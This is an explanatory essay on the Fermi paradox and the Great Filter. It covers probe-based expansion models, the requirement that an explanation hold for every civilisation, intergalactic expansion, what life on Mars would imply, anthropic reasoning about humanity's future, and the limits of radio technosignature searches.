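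Corbet suggests that civilisations may hear each other before they launch any probes. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might be able to detect a civilisation like ours from about 650 light years away. At the density of civilisations Corbet uses, about ten would lie within that distance. If they all find their neighbours by listening and are bored by what they hear, they may never send any probes. Corbet concedes that this is probably the weakest part of the argument, since every civilisation would have to lose interest. The idea is testable, because we should be able to hear these neighbours fairly soon.

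### Sleeping until the universe is colder

In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that the oldest civilisations might be asleep. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer counterpart of hibernation. They assumed that advanced civilisations care mainly about computing, perhaps because their members live as software, and want to do as much of it as possible over the whole future.

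By a result known as Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T costs at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer that gives off its heat to space cannot do better than this at the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, the background will cool to around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, which will take somewhat more than a trillion years. The same store of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. A civilisation that had explored the Galaxy early on might therefore secure its resources, switch nearly everything off and wait.

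Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such gain. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit removes entropy, or disorder, from the computer's memory, so an equal amount must go somewhere else. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković implicitly assumed that it must go into the cosmic background. But the universe today is full of matter far from its maximum disorder, which can absorb it instead.

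A compressed gas illustrates why the number of bits a civilisation can erase need not depend on temperature. If a gas doubles its volume at temperature T, each molecule can do work of kT ln 2 and takes in the same amount of heat. Erasing one bit at that temperature requires the same amount of work and gives off the same amount of heat. Each molecule's expansion can therefore supply the work to erase one bit and absorb the resulting heat at any temperature. Waiting for the universe to cool does not increase the number of molecules, so a civilisation with such reserves can erase just as many bits by using them now.

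The objection removes the reason for sleeping, at least until those reserves run out. Even if the reason held, sleeping civilisations would not be easy to overlook. Stars like the Sun burn out in about ten billion years, so a civilisation saving energy for a trillion years would want to stop them from radiating it away, yet we see stars burning everywhere.

### Cheap machines and a sharper puzzle

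Ivliev argues that even a civilisation that did most of its computing at home, or slept, would have reason to send a few probes elsewhere as backups. The deciding factor is whether it has reached "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", the stage at which machines can mine, build, repair and launch things in space with little help from their makers. Ivliev guesses that humanity might reach this stage in 50 to 200 years.

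Exploring takes a tiny fraction of the energy that settling does. The energy for one of Ashworth's ships would accelerate about 150 billion ten-kilogram probes to a hundredth of the speed of light, leaving aside losses and the fuel for slowing down. That is enough to send one to every star in the Galaxy without any probe copying itself. With limited copying, where each successful probe builds two or three more, Ivliev expects between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

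Ivliev expects the probes to be very hard to see. They would be small and mostly dormant, communicate rarely, use little local material and keep away from planets with life. Their makers would limit the probes' self-copying to keep it under control. A civilisation could spread through much of the Galaxy this way without producing the waste heat or giant structures that some astronomers look for.

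Ivliev thinks that machines needing little energy make the puzzle worse, because they remove a good reason for everyone to stay at home. Ivliev writes the condition for sending backups as pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys the home system's civilisation, V is the value that civilisation places on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its energy that the programme uses. For a civilisation that uses 10¹⁶ watts, launching one probe a year takes about one part in seven billion of its energy, so almost any concern for the future would justify doing it.

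The condition omits the chance s that a backup works and the risk r that the probes themselves cause a disaster, both of which matter more than the energy. When the energy needed is negligible, sending probes makes sense only if ps is greater than r. Corbet expects fear of this added risk to hold civilisations back, and low energy use does not reduce the risk. Ivliev answers that the makers could ban open-ended copying or send probes that cannot copy themselves. This is a good answer, because they would still have the resources to reach every star. A civilisation would rule out every kind of probe only if it regarded even a simple, inert archive as dangerous.

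Ivliev lists four remaining explanations: no old civilisation close enough to reach us got to this stage, such civilisations spread much more thinly than expected, their probes are here but we cannot detect them, or they all refuse to send any. Ivliev prefers the first because it does not require many independent civilisations to show the same restraint.

That preference relies on the fact that we haven't found any probes, which is weak evidence if they are as inconspicuous as Ivliev says. Haqq-Misra and Baum pointed out that objects between one and ten metres across could be in the asteroid belt or other stable orbits without our noticing. A dormant ten-kilogram machine would probably be even smaller.

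## How many exceptions each answer can survive

Fear, self-destruction, slow growth or boredom could each explain why one civilisation never came here, but to explain Fact A, the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, each must hold for every civilisation. This universality requirement is harder to meet the more civilisations there have been and the farther an exception would get.

### The monocultural fallacy

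Hart dismissed any mechanism that works only 90 percent of the time. He accepted that one or two civilisations might have destroyed themselves in a nuclear war, but not that every one of 10,000 had. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to the mistake of applying an explanation that could fit one culture of one species to every culture of every species in the Galaxy's history.

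Some argue that even a single species can contain many cultures. Europeans before the fifteenth century had little inclination to cross the Atlantic, yet small groups did so twice. Once settlements are so far apart that a message takes longer than a lifetime to arrive, no government can hold them together, and each will develop its own customs. A species that has spread to a thousand star systems therefore has a thousand chances to produce an exception.

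Wright and colleagues set three tests for the claim that growth always ends in collapse. Its proponents must give a plausible mechanism that makes collapse inevitable. They must explain why the collapse stops settlement of other stars as well as growth at home. They must also explain why the mechanism works on every species, and on every colony of each species, for all time. Wright and colleagues think the "sustainability" arguments of Haqq-Misra and Baum fail all three tests.

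Self-destruction holds up better over time than restraint as an explanation, because an extinct civilisation can never take up star travel, while a peaceful one that stays at home still might. The longer such peaceful civilisations survive, the less their restraint explains. Suppose that one of them has a one in 10,000 chance of taking up star travel in each millennium. The chance that it does so at some point is about 10 percent over a million years and 99.995 percent over a hundred million years.

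### Ten billion civilisations or a hundred

Let N now be the number of civilisations that have ever arisen in the Galaxy, not the number alive at one time, and let q be the chance that any one of them escapes whatever stops the rest. If they escape or fail independently, the chance that none escapes is

(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−Nq)

The approximation is good when q is small. The last column of the table gives the value of q at which the chance of no exceptions is 50%.

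| Civilisations so far, N | Chance of no exception if 1 percent escape | Even chance of no exception if q is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 in 15 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 145 |
| 10,000 | About one in 10⁴⁴ | 1 in 14,000 |
| 10 billion | Effectively zero | 1 in 14 billion |

Crawford puts the total at ten billion civilisations if the Galaxy produces one a year. No known social or technological tendency is reliable to one part in 14 billion, so Hart's objection is overwhelming in that case. It is rather weak if there have been only 100 civilisations. If 99 percent of civilisations find a dangerous technology and it destroys 99 percent of those, there is a 13 percent chance that none of the 100 survives. That is unlikely but not absurd, and the chance that none reaches us would be higher still if some survivors were reluctant to travel.

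Wright and colleagues argue that anyone who says the explanation only had to work a few times concedes that intelligent life is rare, which is what Hart concluded. They are mostly right, because rarity accounts for most of the reduction. Going from the Galaxy's hundred billion stars to 100 civilisations takes nine factors of ten, and going from there to about one expansive civilisation takes only two more. But a Galaxy that has had 100 civilisations is still very different from one that has had only ours, and we would learn something about what becomes of species like us from the last two factors of ten.

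The requirement is also much stricter for Fact A than for the Great Silence. An answer to the Great Silence can survive thousands of exceptions, such as civilisations that avoid self-destruction, stay at home and transmit from the far side of the Galaxy, because our searches could easily have missed them.

### Exceptions from other galaxies

So far the calculation has assumed that only the Milky Way matters. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilisation able to cross between stars could also cross between galaxies, since the main difference is that the journey takes longer. In its scenario for humans, automated machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures the Sun's light. The swarm powers fixed launchers that fire probes straight at distant galaxies, so the probes need fuel only to slow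 down.

Each probe carries a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, an optimistic estimate based on what seeds and bacteria can do. The upper estimate is 500 tonnes. At 99 percent of the speed of light, hitting a speck of about a billionth of a gram would release as much energy as a grenade, so the plan allows for 40 probes per galaxy at that speed and two at the lower speeds.

| Speed of probes | Sun's output needed for the launch | Galaxies within reach | Galaxies that could have reached us by launching two billion years ago |
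|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 30 minutes | 116 million | 2.6 million |
| 80% | 6 hours | 762 million | 9.6 million |
| 99% | 2.3 hours | 4.1 billion | 17 million |

With the 500-tonne machine, the launches would use between about 900 and 11,000 years of the Sun's energy output, which is still very little for a civilisation that lasts a million years.

This largely cancels the benefit of partial rarity. If 2.6 million galaxies had each produced just one civilisation by two billion years ago, q would have to be below one in 3.7 million for there to be at least an even chance that none of them sent probes here. If each had produced 100, q would have to be below one in 370 million.

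In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping turned the same idea into a simple model of how much of the universe ought to be full by now. Each galaxy has a chance λ per billion years of launching a wave that spreads at speed u in all directions and never stops. A galaxy counts as filled if it launched a wave itself or if a wave from elsewhere has reached it. The filled fraction is

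f = 1 − e^(−λT − X)

where T is the time since launches became possible and X is the expected number of waves from other galaxies that have had time to arrive. X does the same job here as Nq did for the Milky Way. It is given by

X = (4π/3) n λ u³ ∫ [∫ dt″/a(t″)]³ dt′

Here n is the number of galaxies per unit volume today, and a is the size of the universe relative to its present size. The inner integral runs from a launch at time t′ until now. Multiplied by u, it gives the distance the wave has covered, measured by today's spacing of the galaxies. The outer integral sums over all possible launch times.

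Kipping assumes that launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which gives the first planets as long as the Earth took to produce us. Waves travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would then fill half the universe if one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough, because the volume a wave fills grows with the cube of its speed. A later start makes only a modest difference. If nobody could launch until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, filling half the universe with the slower waves would require one launch per 240,000 galaxies.

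Just ten times as many launches would turn a half-full universe into one that is 99.9% full, because the unfilled share halves each time X rises by 0.69.

### Why an expanding universe fills faster

The slow case is easy to check by hand for a universe that does not expand. A wave launched s billion years ago has filled a sphere of volume (4π/3)u³s³. Adding up the waves from every launch date gives

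X = (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴

A tenth of the speed of light is about 30.7 megaparsecs per billion years (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). There is roughly one galaxy per hundred cubic megaparsecs, T is 9.3 billion years, and Kipping's value of λ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. These numbers make X about 0.25, and 1 − e^(−0.25) is 22 percent. The galaxy's own chance of launching, λT, is one in a million, too small to affect the result.

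The full calculation gives 50 percent because galaxies used to be closer together. When the first waves set out, the universe was about 41 percent of its present size, so a wave passed many more galaxies per million light years than it would today. Measured by today's spacing, the earliest waves reach about one and a half times as far and take in about three and a half times as many galaxies. Later waves gain less, and X rises overall from 0.25 to 0.69.

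Kipping nevertheless describes cosmic expansion as "almost like a friction" (quoted in Williams, 2026, *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*). Both descriptions are correct, but they use different comparisons. Expansion helps the waves compared with a universe where galaxies had always been as far apart as they are now, but hinders them compared with one where galaxies had stayed as close as they were at the first launches.

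If every galaxy has had 100 civilisations, one launch in a million galaxies means that one civilisation in 100 million launched a wave. The Milky Way alone would allow one in 145. To keep that looser figure, we would have to suppose that there has been only about one civilisation for every 7,000 galaxies. To avoid this, a defender of self-destruction or restraint has to hold that crossing between galaxies is much harder than crossing between stars. That isn't unreasonable, since a probe travelling to the nearest large galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would have to keep working, or remain repairable, for about 25 million years.

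### Civilisations that expand at half the speed of light

Olson (2014) took the question beyond the Galaxy before Kipping did. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson compared the spread of life through the universe to bubbles forming in a liquid that is starting to boil. The bubbles appear at random, grow at a steady rate and eventually meet. The model does not require most civilisations to expand. If nearly all turn inward, they take up almost no room, and the few that expand can grow very large before they meet a rival.

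*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), a later paper that uses the same approach, expresses the rate at which expansive civilisations appear as the rate at which civilisations reach our stage multiplied by the fraction q that go on to expand. An empty sky limits only that product, so we can't use it to tell whether civilisations are rare or common but restrained.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, proposed that expansive civilisations exist and will reach us fairly soon. In their three-parameter model, these "grabby" civilisations spread at a common speed, visibly change whatever they control, and stop only when they meet each other. The chance that one has appeared in a given region by time t is (t/k)^n.

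| Parameter | Where the estimate comes from | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power, n | The number of hard steps in the Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Timescale, k | The assumption that today is a typical date for such a civilisation to begin | Set by the universe's age of 13.8 billion years |
| Speed of expansion | The absence of visibly altered regions in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

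The argument for the high speed is that we don't see these civilisations. If they spread slowly, their light would reach us long before they did, and we should see huge altered patches in the sky. If they spread almost as fast as light, most of those close enough to see would already be here, and we would never have evolved.

On these estimates, expanding alien civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

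The reason for believing in expansive civilisations is that humans seem to have arrived early. If life needs n hard steps, a planet's chance of completing them grows as the nth power of the time it has. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth has a million times the chance. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, so most civilisations ought to appear around small stars in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that expansive civilisations will soon have taken all the available space, so a species like ours can only appear before then.

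All of this depends on the hard steps. Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared roughly when the Earth became fit for them. If they are right, there may be no steep power law, and the date of our appearance may be much less puzzling. The puzzle also disappears if planets around small stars are uninhabitable, but Hanson and colleagues doubt that they are, because advanced life might not have to follow the Earth's path. Kipping assumed a constant launch rate partly to avoid this dispute.

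The model also implies that we should expect quiet neighbours only if very few civilisations become expansive. Let R be the number of civilisations for each one that becomes expansive, so that q is 1/R. Hanson and colleagues find that R must exceed about 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our Galaxy, and ten million for us to expect one to be active now, if each lasts a million years. The expected number rises in proportion to R, so 100 past civilisations in the Galaxy would need an R of about a million. This requirement is more lenient than Kipping's threshold because a power law puts most births late, when waves have had little time to spread, and because Hanson and colleagues assume less than a hundredth as many stars per unit volume.

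A high R is a reason to doubt that humanity will be able to expand. But it does not necessarily mean extinction, because R includes every civilisation that cannot or will not expand.

Ivliev's quiet probes would violate the assumption that expansion is visible. Hanson and colleagues allow for a milder version, in which the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed. We could then infer nothing about the speed of expansion from our empty-looking sky, and astronomers might find faint circular borders between altered regions and natural ones. But quietness does not explain Fact A if the machines should have reached the Earth.

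### When everyone has the same reason

The formula e^(−Nq) treats civilisations as independent of one another. That is reasonable for explanations based on taste or politics, but not for those based on a cause that all civilisations share. If no machine can survive 10,000 years in interstellar space, the same limit would hold back even ten billion civilisations, and their shared failure to spread would not be a coincidence.

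A shared cause changes the arithmetic. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that some limit stops every civilisation, and that otherwise 1 percent escape. With ten billion civilisations, the chance that none has escaped is then 10 percent instead of effectively zero. Someone who initially gave equal odds to ten billion civilisations and to none besides ours should, given the silence, put the chance of a crowded Galaxy at one in eleven. The silence is strong evidence against a crowded Galaxy but does not rule it out, and its strength depends on how plausible the shared limit was to start with.

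Hart recognised this, so he answered the physical explanations separately, by calculating fuel and travel times. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures strengthen his answer on energy. They help much less on reliability, because nobody has built a machine that still works after ten thousand years, let alone one that can then build a factory.

An economic cause is partly physical and partly cultural. The speed of light limits every civilisation to the same poor return, with nothing coming back from a distant colony for centuries. Whether that return is too poor to justify a colony depends on what a civilisation's members want and how long they live, which can vary. Wright and colleagues point out that the Galaxy would fill even if each colony launched only one ship every 10,000 years, for any reason at all, and Europeans had various social and political reasons for settling America and Australia.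 Drake cautioned that nobody knows whether the human example is relevant to the Galaxy at large. The same doubt applies to any human evidence that civilisations would find the journey pointless.

### Whether one exception is enough

The universality requirement rests on the premise that a civilisation which starts to spread will keep going. Williams reports that Carl Sagan and William Newman objected in 1983 that Hart and Tipler had simply assumed unlimited expansion and colonies that last for millions or even billions of years. Hanson and colleagues concede that the tendency to expand is not a strict law of nature. They defend the premise by comparing expansion to the spread of species, diseases and innovations, which local failures rarely stop over a wide area.

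As in Landis's percolation model, a wave of settlement dies out if its settlements found too few others. If each founds m lasting new ones on average, and m is below one, a wave reaches an average of 1/(1 − m) systems, or ten when m is 0.9. If 1 percent of ten billion civilisations set out for the stars, these 100 million exceptions would then reach about a billion systems between them, or one in a hundred. The chance that any of them came here would be about 1 percent.

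If m is above one, a single exception can be enough. If m is 1.1 and the number of new settlements varies at random, a wave has an 18 percent chance of never dying out. With six such waves, the odds are better than even that at least one fills the Galaxy. Kipping's model counts only the waves that never stall, so his limit of one launch per million galaxies applies to successful waves, and many more civilisations may have tried.

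This moves the dispute from what civilisations want to what they can do. An answer that keeps m below one must do so for every civilisation, including the one with the best ships, but limits on technology are more likely to be universal than limits on curiosity. The answer must also hold for civilisations that launch many probes at once. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest scheme launches about 230 million, two for each galaxy. To keep m below one in that scheme, fewer than one in 230 million probes could arrive and found a lasting settlement that launches probes of its own.

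## What the silence implies about humanity's own future

If our ancestors did not already pass the Great Filter, humanity may still face it. Hanson argued in 1998 that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, "the bleaker our future chances probably are". If life, complex cells and intelligence arise easily, something that happens later must explain the silence, and humanity has not yet gone through it.

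Bostrom therefore hopes that space probes find only dead rock on Mars and on Jupiter's moon Europa. Bacteria would be bad news, something like a trilobite worse, and a vertebrate "a crushing blow", because each would show that more of the path to our stage of development is easy. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) likewise concludes that finding life anywhere would be worse news the closer that life is to our own stage.

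### Microbes on Mars

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this inference. The probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

Suppose the filter could be in any one of three places, each with a probability of one third. Life may almost never start (a hard origin), life may almost never get from microbes to our stage (a hard later step), or civilisations like ours may almost never spread to the stars (a late filter). If we discovered that life had started independently on both Earth and Mars, a hard origin would no longer be believable. The discovery is equally likely under the other two hypotheses, so the probability of a late filter would rise from a third to a half.

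Someone who began with 90 percent on a hard origin and 5 percent on each of the others would also end up at 50 percent for a late filter. That is a tenfold increase, so the discovery is worst news for those who were most confident that life is rare.

Bostrom's argument requires life that evolved independently of life on Earth. Impacts blast rocks off Mars, and some of them have landed on Earth. If microbes can survive that trip, Martian life could be descended from ours, or ours from Martian life. If so, life started only once on the two planets, and it had to start at least once for us to be here. Finding life on Mars would then show that life can travel between planets, but not that it starts easily.

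The table assumes that if life starts easily, there is a 10 percent chance it started separately on Mars. It also assumes a 10 percent chance, whether or not life starts easily, that meteorites carried life between the planets.

| What we find on Mars | Chance if the origin is hard | Chance if the origin is easy | Late filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes with a separate origin | Almost 0 | 10% | 50% |
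| Microbes related to ours | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| Microbes of unknown ancestry | 10% | 19% | 40% |
| Nothing, after a thorough search | 90% | 81% | 32% |

On these numbers, a lifeless Mars is little comfort. It would be much more reassuring if an easy origin gave life a 90 percent chance of starting separately on Mars, instead of 10 percent. Finding no life there would then cut the probability of a late filter to 8 percent.

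Nobody has found life on Mars, but in September 2025 NASA announced a potential biosignature in a sample its Perseverance rover had taken from a rock called Cheyava Falls. According to Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026), the evidence consists of ancient water, organic carbon and chemical reactions that could have supplied microbes with energy, and is not a detection of life.

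The case for ancient life on Mars became somewhat stronger in June 2026. *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules* (Thompson, 2026) reports that rover data confirmed large carbon molecules in the same rock formation. *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (Gohd, 2026) reports hundreds of detections in two mudstones. But according to *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026), ordinary chemistry can also make such molecules, and only samples returned to Earth can settle the question.

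Even on a generous reading, in which the findings are five times as likely on a planet that once had life as on one that never did, they raise the probability of a late filter only from 33 to 36 percent under the table's assumptions.

### When one easy step suggests another

The Mars calculation assumes that an easy origin of life tells us nothing about how easy the later steps are. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested how much depends on this. They let r be the chance that a suitable planet develops simple life, s the chance that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours, and q the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. With N planets, the probability of silence is

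(1 − rsq)^N

The number of planets, N, may be around 10²², so the product rsq must be tiny. The table shows how the expected value of q would change if we found primitive life on one other planet, given 10²² planets and three different starting assumptions about r, s and q.

| Starting assumption | Expected q, given the silence | Expected q after finding primitive life |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, all values equally likely | 3.8% | 2.0% |
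| Independent, all orders of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ equally likely | 0.42% | 0.35% |
| All three equal, with the same spread over orders of magnitude | One in 5 billion | One in 43 million |

If r, s and q are independent, finding primitive life would be bad news, as Hanson and Bostrom claim, but not catastrophic. Finding another civilisation at our own stage would be far worse, reducing the 3.8 percent to about one in 10¹⁹.

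If r, s and q are always equal, finding primitive life is good news, because a universe that produces life easily also lets civilisations thrive. But the outlook is dreadful whether or not we find it, because the silence implies that the product of the three equal numbers is tiny, so none of them can be much above one in 20 million. Verendel and Häggström consider this assumption too extreme to be a good choice. They use it to show that the inference needs some assumption about how the steps are related, and they prove that finding primitive life is still good news if the three numbers occasionally differ.

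### What our own existence adds

So far, we have assumed that our own existence is no evidence about where the filter is. It can be evidence under the two rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the result depends on which observers you count yourself among. If you count only people at our stage of development, the probability of a late filter stays at one third, since such people exist somewhere under each hypothesis. If you also count future humans, it would be surprising for us to be this early if humanity had a long future. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion, and about 100 billion have been born so far. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is one half if the total is 200 billion and one in 2,000 if it is 200 trillion, so the short future becomes a thousand times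 as likely as the long one.

The doomsday argument, which Richard Gott and John Leslie defended, does not rely on the silence. Hanson thinks it deserves attention but depends more heavily on other assumptions than the case for a large filter does.

The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses under which more observers exist, and Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that it makes a late filter likely. If the steps behind us were easy, more planets reach our stage and more observers find themselves in our position, so the assumption favours easy early steps. But the whole filter must be large enough to explain the silence, so the steps ahead of us would then have to be hard.

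Suppose that only one planet in ten billion gets through the whole filter. If the filter is entirely behind us, one planet in ten billion reaches our stage, whereas if it is entirely ahead, every planet does. The self-indication assumption therefore multiplies the odds of a late filter by ten billion, which raises a probability of one third to near certainty. Finding microbes on Mars would then barely change the estimate, because anyone who accepts the assumption has already rejected the idea that life rarely begins.

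In *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a later summary of a thesis on the subject, Grace argues that self-sampling also tends to favour larger filters ahead, as long as the observers you count include some who have passed them.

*sia wont doom you* objects that Grace's original version leaves out time. This matters because we know roughly how old the Galaxy is, and a civilisation that appears before most others will see a silent sky even if nothing stops it later.

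*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* meets this objection by counting only civilisations that reach our stage now, in space that nobody has settled. Let γ be the rate at which such civilisations appear, q the fraction that go on to expand, v their speed, and s a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The number of observers in our position is proportional to

γe^(−γqv³s)

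If every order of magnitude of γ is initially equally likely, summing over all of them gives a weight of 1/(qv³). This favours low values of q, because many civilisations can then appear without filling the space in which others might arise. Someone who initially considers a q of 50 percent and a q of 1 percent equally likely should end up 98 percent sure of the lower value.

If expansion requires a civilisation to get past several independent obstacles, the estimated chance of getting past each one falls in the same way, so we can't assume that harmless obstacles account for the whole drop. Searching the sky and finding nobody would not restore the original estimate of q. If humanity began to expand, we would no longer need the warning, and the estimate would return exactly to its original value.

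The same reasoning implies that the maximum practical speed of spacecraft is probably low, which we can test sooner. Someone undecided between a limit of a tenth of the speed of light and one of nine tenths should become 99.9 percent sure of the lower one. If engineers find that much faster spacecraft are practical, that would be evidence against the self-indication assumption or the model of expansion, and so against this version of the warning.

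Kipping applied self-indication to the fraction of the universe that expanding waves have filled. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, that fraction is f = 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is the rate at which galaxies launch waves and k combines the other terms in the formula. If civilisations like ours appear in proportion to λ, the number of observers in unfilled space is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This number is small when λ is low, because few civilisations appear, and also when λ is high, because little unfilled space remains. It is largest when kλ = 1, where f is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

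On this view, other civilizations have already filled much of the universe, and humanity's future may depend on when they arrive here. This is compatible with a low q. For any given q, the number of observers like us peaks when 63 percent of the universe is full, but the peak number is proportional to 1/q.

If every order of magnitude of λ was equally likely to begin with, the weighting makes every filled fraction from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, so the 63 percent is not a forecast. Kipping calls the calculation heuristic and notes that nobody has a definitive theory of anthropic reasoning. Self-sampling gives little reason to prefer any filled fraction, as long as some space remains unfilled.

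*Where is everybody?*, an analysis from October 2026, illustrates how much the answer depends on the way we reason from our own existence. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote it at Ethan Mollick's request, and no person has checked the numbers. It gives a 73 percent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way, with nobody on the way from elsewhere, if our existence is not treated as evidence. The chance falls to 54 percent if we treat ourselves as random people from all civilisations, and below 1 percent if we treat universes with more civilisations like ours as more probable. Under the assumptions behind other well-known views, it ranges from 13 to 94 percent.

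### Why the self-indication argument may prove too much

Mark Xu describes a standard objection to self-indication in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. In a hypothetical case, physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother running an experiment to decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is a trillion times as likely. Most people find this absurd, but Grace's argument works the same way.

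Xu also argues that self-indication does not imply a late filter if applied consistently. A civilisation that spread across galaxies could simulate people in our apparent situation on computers. If these simulated people outnumbered the people on all the planets in Grace's scenario by a trillion to one, self-indication would favour our being simulated by the same factor. We should then conclude that we are probably simulated, and would have no strong view about late filters in the unsimulated world.

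This is less reassuring than it sounds. Grace's argument still applies if we are not simulated, and if we are, whoever runs the simulation might well stop it before we reach the stars, since simulating a galaxy-spanning civilisation would take far more computing power than simulating one planet. The better response is to doubt self-indication itself, which Xu does not endorse either.

### How much of a warning is left

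Without self-indication, the silence is fairly weak evidence of a late filter, because the sky may well be silent without one. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy at 52 percent before considering any searches. If silence is certain with a late filter and 52 percent likely without one, observing it less than doubles the odds of a late filter. Someone who initially gave a late filter a 10 percent chance should raise that to about 18 percent. Replacing the 52 percent with the 30 percent that Sandberg and colleagues obtained from other researchers' estimates gives 27 percent. Any other cause of silence, such as civilisations that hide, would lower both results.

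A late filter may also be harmless. If travel between the stars is impractical, humanity could still flourish around the Sun for a very long time. Evidence for such a limit would make the silence less of a reason to fear extinction, because the limit would explain why nobody has come.

*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* argues that, given a choice, we should prefer a late filter to an early one, so it is confused to treat evidence for a late filter as bad news. The preference is reasonable, since an early filter would probably have prevented us from existing. But we already know that we exist and don't know how much of the filter remains, so learning that most of it does would still be bad news for us.

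Direct evidence about a particular danger should usually count for more than the silence. We can study how a disease spreads and how well defences work, but we cannot learn from the silence whether to worry about weapons, disease or something nobody has thought of. Verendel and Häggström call for humility because we have neither solid evidence for the starting probabilities nor enough data to outweigh them.

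### Precautions that others would have taken

Hanson thought a warning could be useful. If a late filter is likely, at least one of the disasters people worry about must be much more probable than it looks. He suggested protecting ecosystems even if that substantially slowed economic growth, taking special care with physics experiments, and building sealed habitats where some people could survive a disaster.

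Shulman pointed out that such precautions are unlikely to save us from a late filter, because other civilisations would have thought of them too. He compared our position to the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always expected to find him. If nearly every civilisation fails, our adopting a plan is strong evidence that the plan doesn't work.

If a fraction *a* of civilisations takes a precaution and a fraction *q* of all civilisations survives, those that take the precaution have at most a *q*/*a* chance of surviving. Suppose that one civilisation in a billion survives and one in ten builds refuges. A civilisation with refuges then has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving. A precaution could give us an even chance only if no more than one civilisation in 500 million took it, which rules out anything as obvious as worrying about the Great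 Filter.

The limit is much looser if there have been few civilisations. If the Galaxy has had only 100, there would still be an even chance that none had escaped with q at one in 145. A precaution that one in ten of them took could then succeed in up to 7 percent of the cases where it was tried.

In *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that humanity choose its strategy at random, to escape a danger that destroys every civilisation however it tries to avoid it. But if other civilisations do the same, the silence is evidence against this approach too. If one strategy in a thousand worked and every civilisation chose at random, one in a thousand would survive. If there have been billions of civilisations, that would leave millions of survivors, far too many to fit the silence.

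Shulman's point is not a reason to give up on precautions, because we don't know that there is a late filter. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a late filter that almost no civilization survives, and that otherwise humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction, which refuges would halve. Building refuges would raise our chance of survival by five percentage points, and almost all of that gain comes from the possibility that the filter is behind us.

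## What searches have found so far

More than sixty years of searches have found no confirmed evidence of extraterrestrial civilizations. How much we can conclude from this depends on what each search could have detected.

### Radio signals and lasers

Astronomers rate a radio search by the weakest transmitter it could have detected, measured as the power the transmitter would need if it broadcast equally in all directions. The planetary radar at Arecibo, the most powerful transmitter humans have built, put out about a million watts. Its dish concentrated that power into a narrow beam, so anyone in the beam received as strong a signal as they would from a 20-trillion-watt transmitter broadcasting in all directions. A signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a transmitter ten times as far away must be a hundred times as powerful to be detected.

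Most searches look for signals only a few hertz wide, because no known natural source produces signals that narrow. Breakthrough Listen, a large search programme, found none around 1,327 nearby stars. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) reports a pilot search of the sky opposite the Sun with the Allen Telescope Array in California. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes a search that covers far more sky at lower frequencies but can detect only stronger signals.

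Many of our own transmitters now spread their power over a wide band, and these searches would miss such signals. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for wideband signals in nine years of images from the Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico.

| Search | Where astronomers looked | Weakest detectable transmitter (watts) | In Arecibo radars |
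|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Listen | 1,327 nearby stars | 10¹³ | 0.5 |
| Allen Telescope Array | Opposite the Sun, out to 32–79 light years | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
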